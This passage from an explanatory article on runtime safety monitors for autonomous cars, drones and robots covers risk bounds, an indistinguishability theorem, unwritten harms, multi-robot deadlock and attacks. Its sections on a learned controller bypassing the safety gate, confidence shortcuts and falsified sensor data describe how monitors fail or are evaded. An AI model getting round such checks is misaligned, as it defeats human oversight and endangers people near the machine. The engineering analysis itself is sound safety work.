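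This bound doesn't avoid the problem Butler and Finelli described. To reach one failure in a billion hours, Γ and η would both have to be smaller than that, and no practical test could demonstrate it. The evidence for Γ would have to come from assumptions about sensor noise, which may be wrong. Engineers can also miscalculate Γ. For example, if each of 13 state variables has a 95% chance of lying within its own range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 lie within their ranges is only 51%.

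The guarantee also requires that the generator cannot bypass the gate. If it can write directly to the actuators with probability p, the risk is at least p times the rate at which it proposes unsafe actions. A shortcut in the gate's rules can have the same effect. For example, if the gate skips its check whenever a neural network reports high confidence, any unsafe action that the network rates highly will pass unchecked. The gate may use the network's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted actions, but never to widen it.

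Their second theorem covers states that look alike to the sensors. Suppose there is either a plastic bag or a rock on the road, and driving on is safe only if it is a bag. Three numbers describe the gate's problem:

- ᾱ is the probability that the gate's permitted set contains an unsafe action when the object is a rock.
- β is the probability that the gate refuses to let the car drive on when the object is a bag.
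- δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two apart, from 0 if their readings follow identical patterns to 1 if the readings always differ.

The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the proof, the gate lets the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β when a bag is ahead. When a rock is ahead, the readings differ only as much as δ allows, so the gate still lets the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Driving on is an error in this case, so ᾱ must be at least 1 − β − δ.

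If δ is 0 and designers let the car drive on for 1% of rocks, it must refuse to drive on for at least 99% of bags. If δ is 0.5, it must still refuse for at least 49%. This limit applies to every decision rule because it comes from the information in the readings. Better sensors can help. More readings can also help, but not if the two states produce identical readings. For one standard type of sensor model, if the average reading differs between the two states by a tenth of the noise level, 100 readings can raise δ to at most 0.5.

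The car can still be safe despite the theorem. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous state beforehand, for instance by fencing a test track so that no rock can get onto it. The car can also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down enough to stop, or hand control to the backup if no such action exists. The theorem excludes only a gate that reliably stops for rocks and reliably drives on for bags when it can't distinguish them. This also limits how much a learned primary controller can gain from identifying the object correctly, because the gate can't rely on that identification.

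Wan and colleagues' paper is a theoretical draft with no experiments. It also assumes a single gate, whereas a robot with several protected modules, as in SOTER, has several gates on different channels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the risk calculation would have to be redone for such a system.

### Harms outside the safety rule

Even if every calculation is correct, a monitor enforces only the rules that engineers have written down. A rule against new collisions did not protect the woman under the Cruise car from being dragged. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that has to stop its task while carrying a mug. One fallback is to put the mug down, but this requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. A rule that covers only the robot's arm would not account for the mug. Engineers can use hazard analysis and incident reports to add missing rules, but no proof can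 show that the list is complete.

A mission can also fail without breaking any safety rule. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, for example, a car received a faulty command to skip a required checkpoint. Stopping safely doesn't restore the mission. According to *Physical AI*, a robot that has stopped must check whether the area is clear, whether its load is stable and what remains of its task, and it may need a person's help.

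Several protected vehicles can also obstruct one another. In the two-robot simulation by Shivakumar and colleagues, one robot waits if both are heading for the same place, and this rule takes priority over protecting the battery. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if the other robot broke down at the destination, the waiting robot could keep waiting until its battery ran out. A guarantee for the group would need a limit on how long a robot may wait and a proof that covers both robots together.

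Attackers can target the assumptions directly. The University of Illinois paper *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone with two isolated control environments. The drone keeps flying when an attack disables its primary controller, and returns home when it detects a suspicious change to its flight plan. This design protects the drone against an attack on the primary controller, which Simplex already treats as untrusted.

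False sensor data are more dangerous, because the decision module and the backup both rely on the sensors. If an attacker can make a dangerous state produce the same readings as a safe one, δ falls to 0 and no gate can distinguish the two. Independent sensors make this harder, since the attacker has to falsify all their readings consistently. An attacker who can change the decision module's code defeats the design completely. Restarting from read-only memory removes the altered code, but if the vulnerability remains, the attacker can exploit it again as soon as the computer is running.
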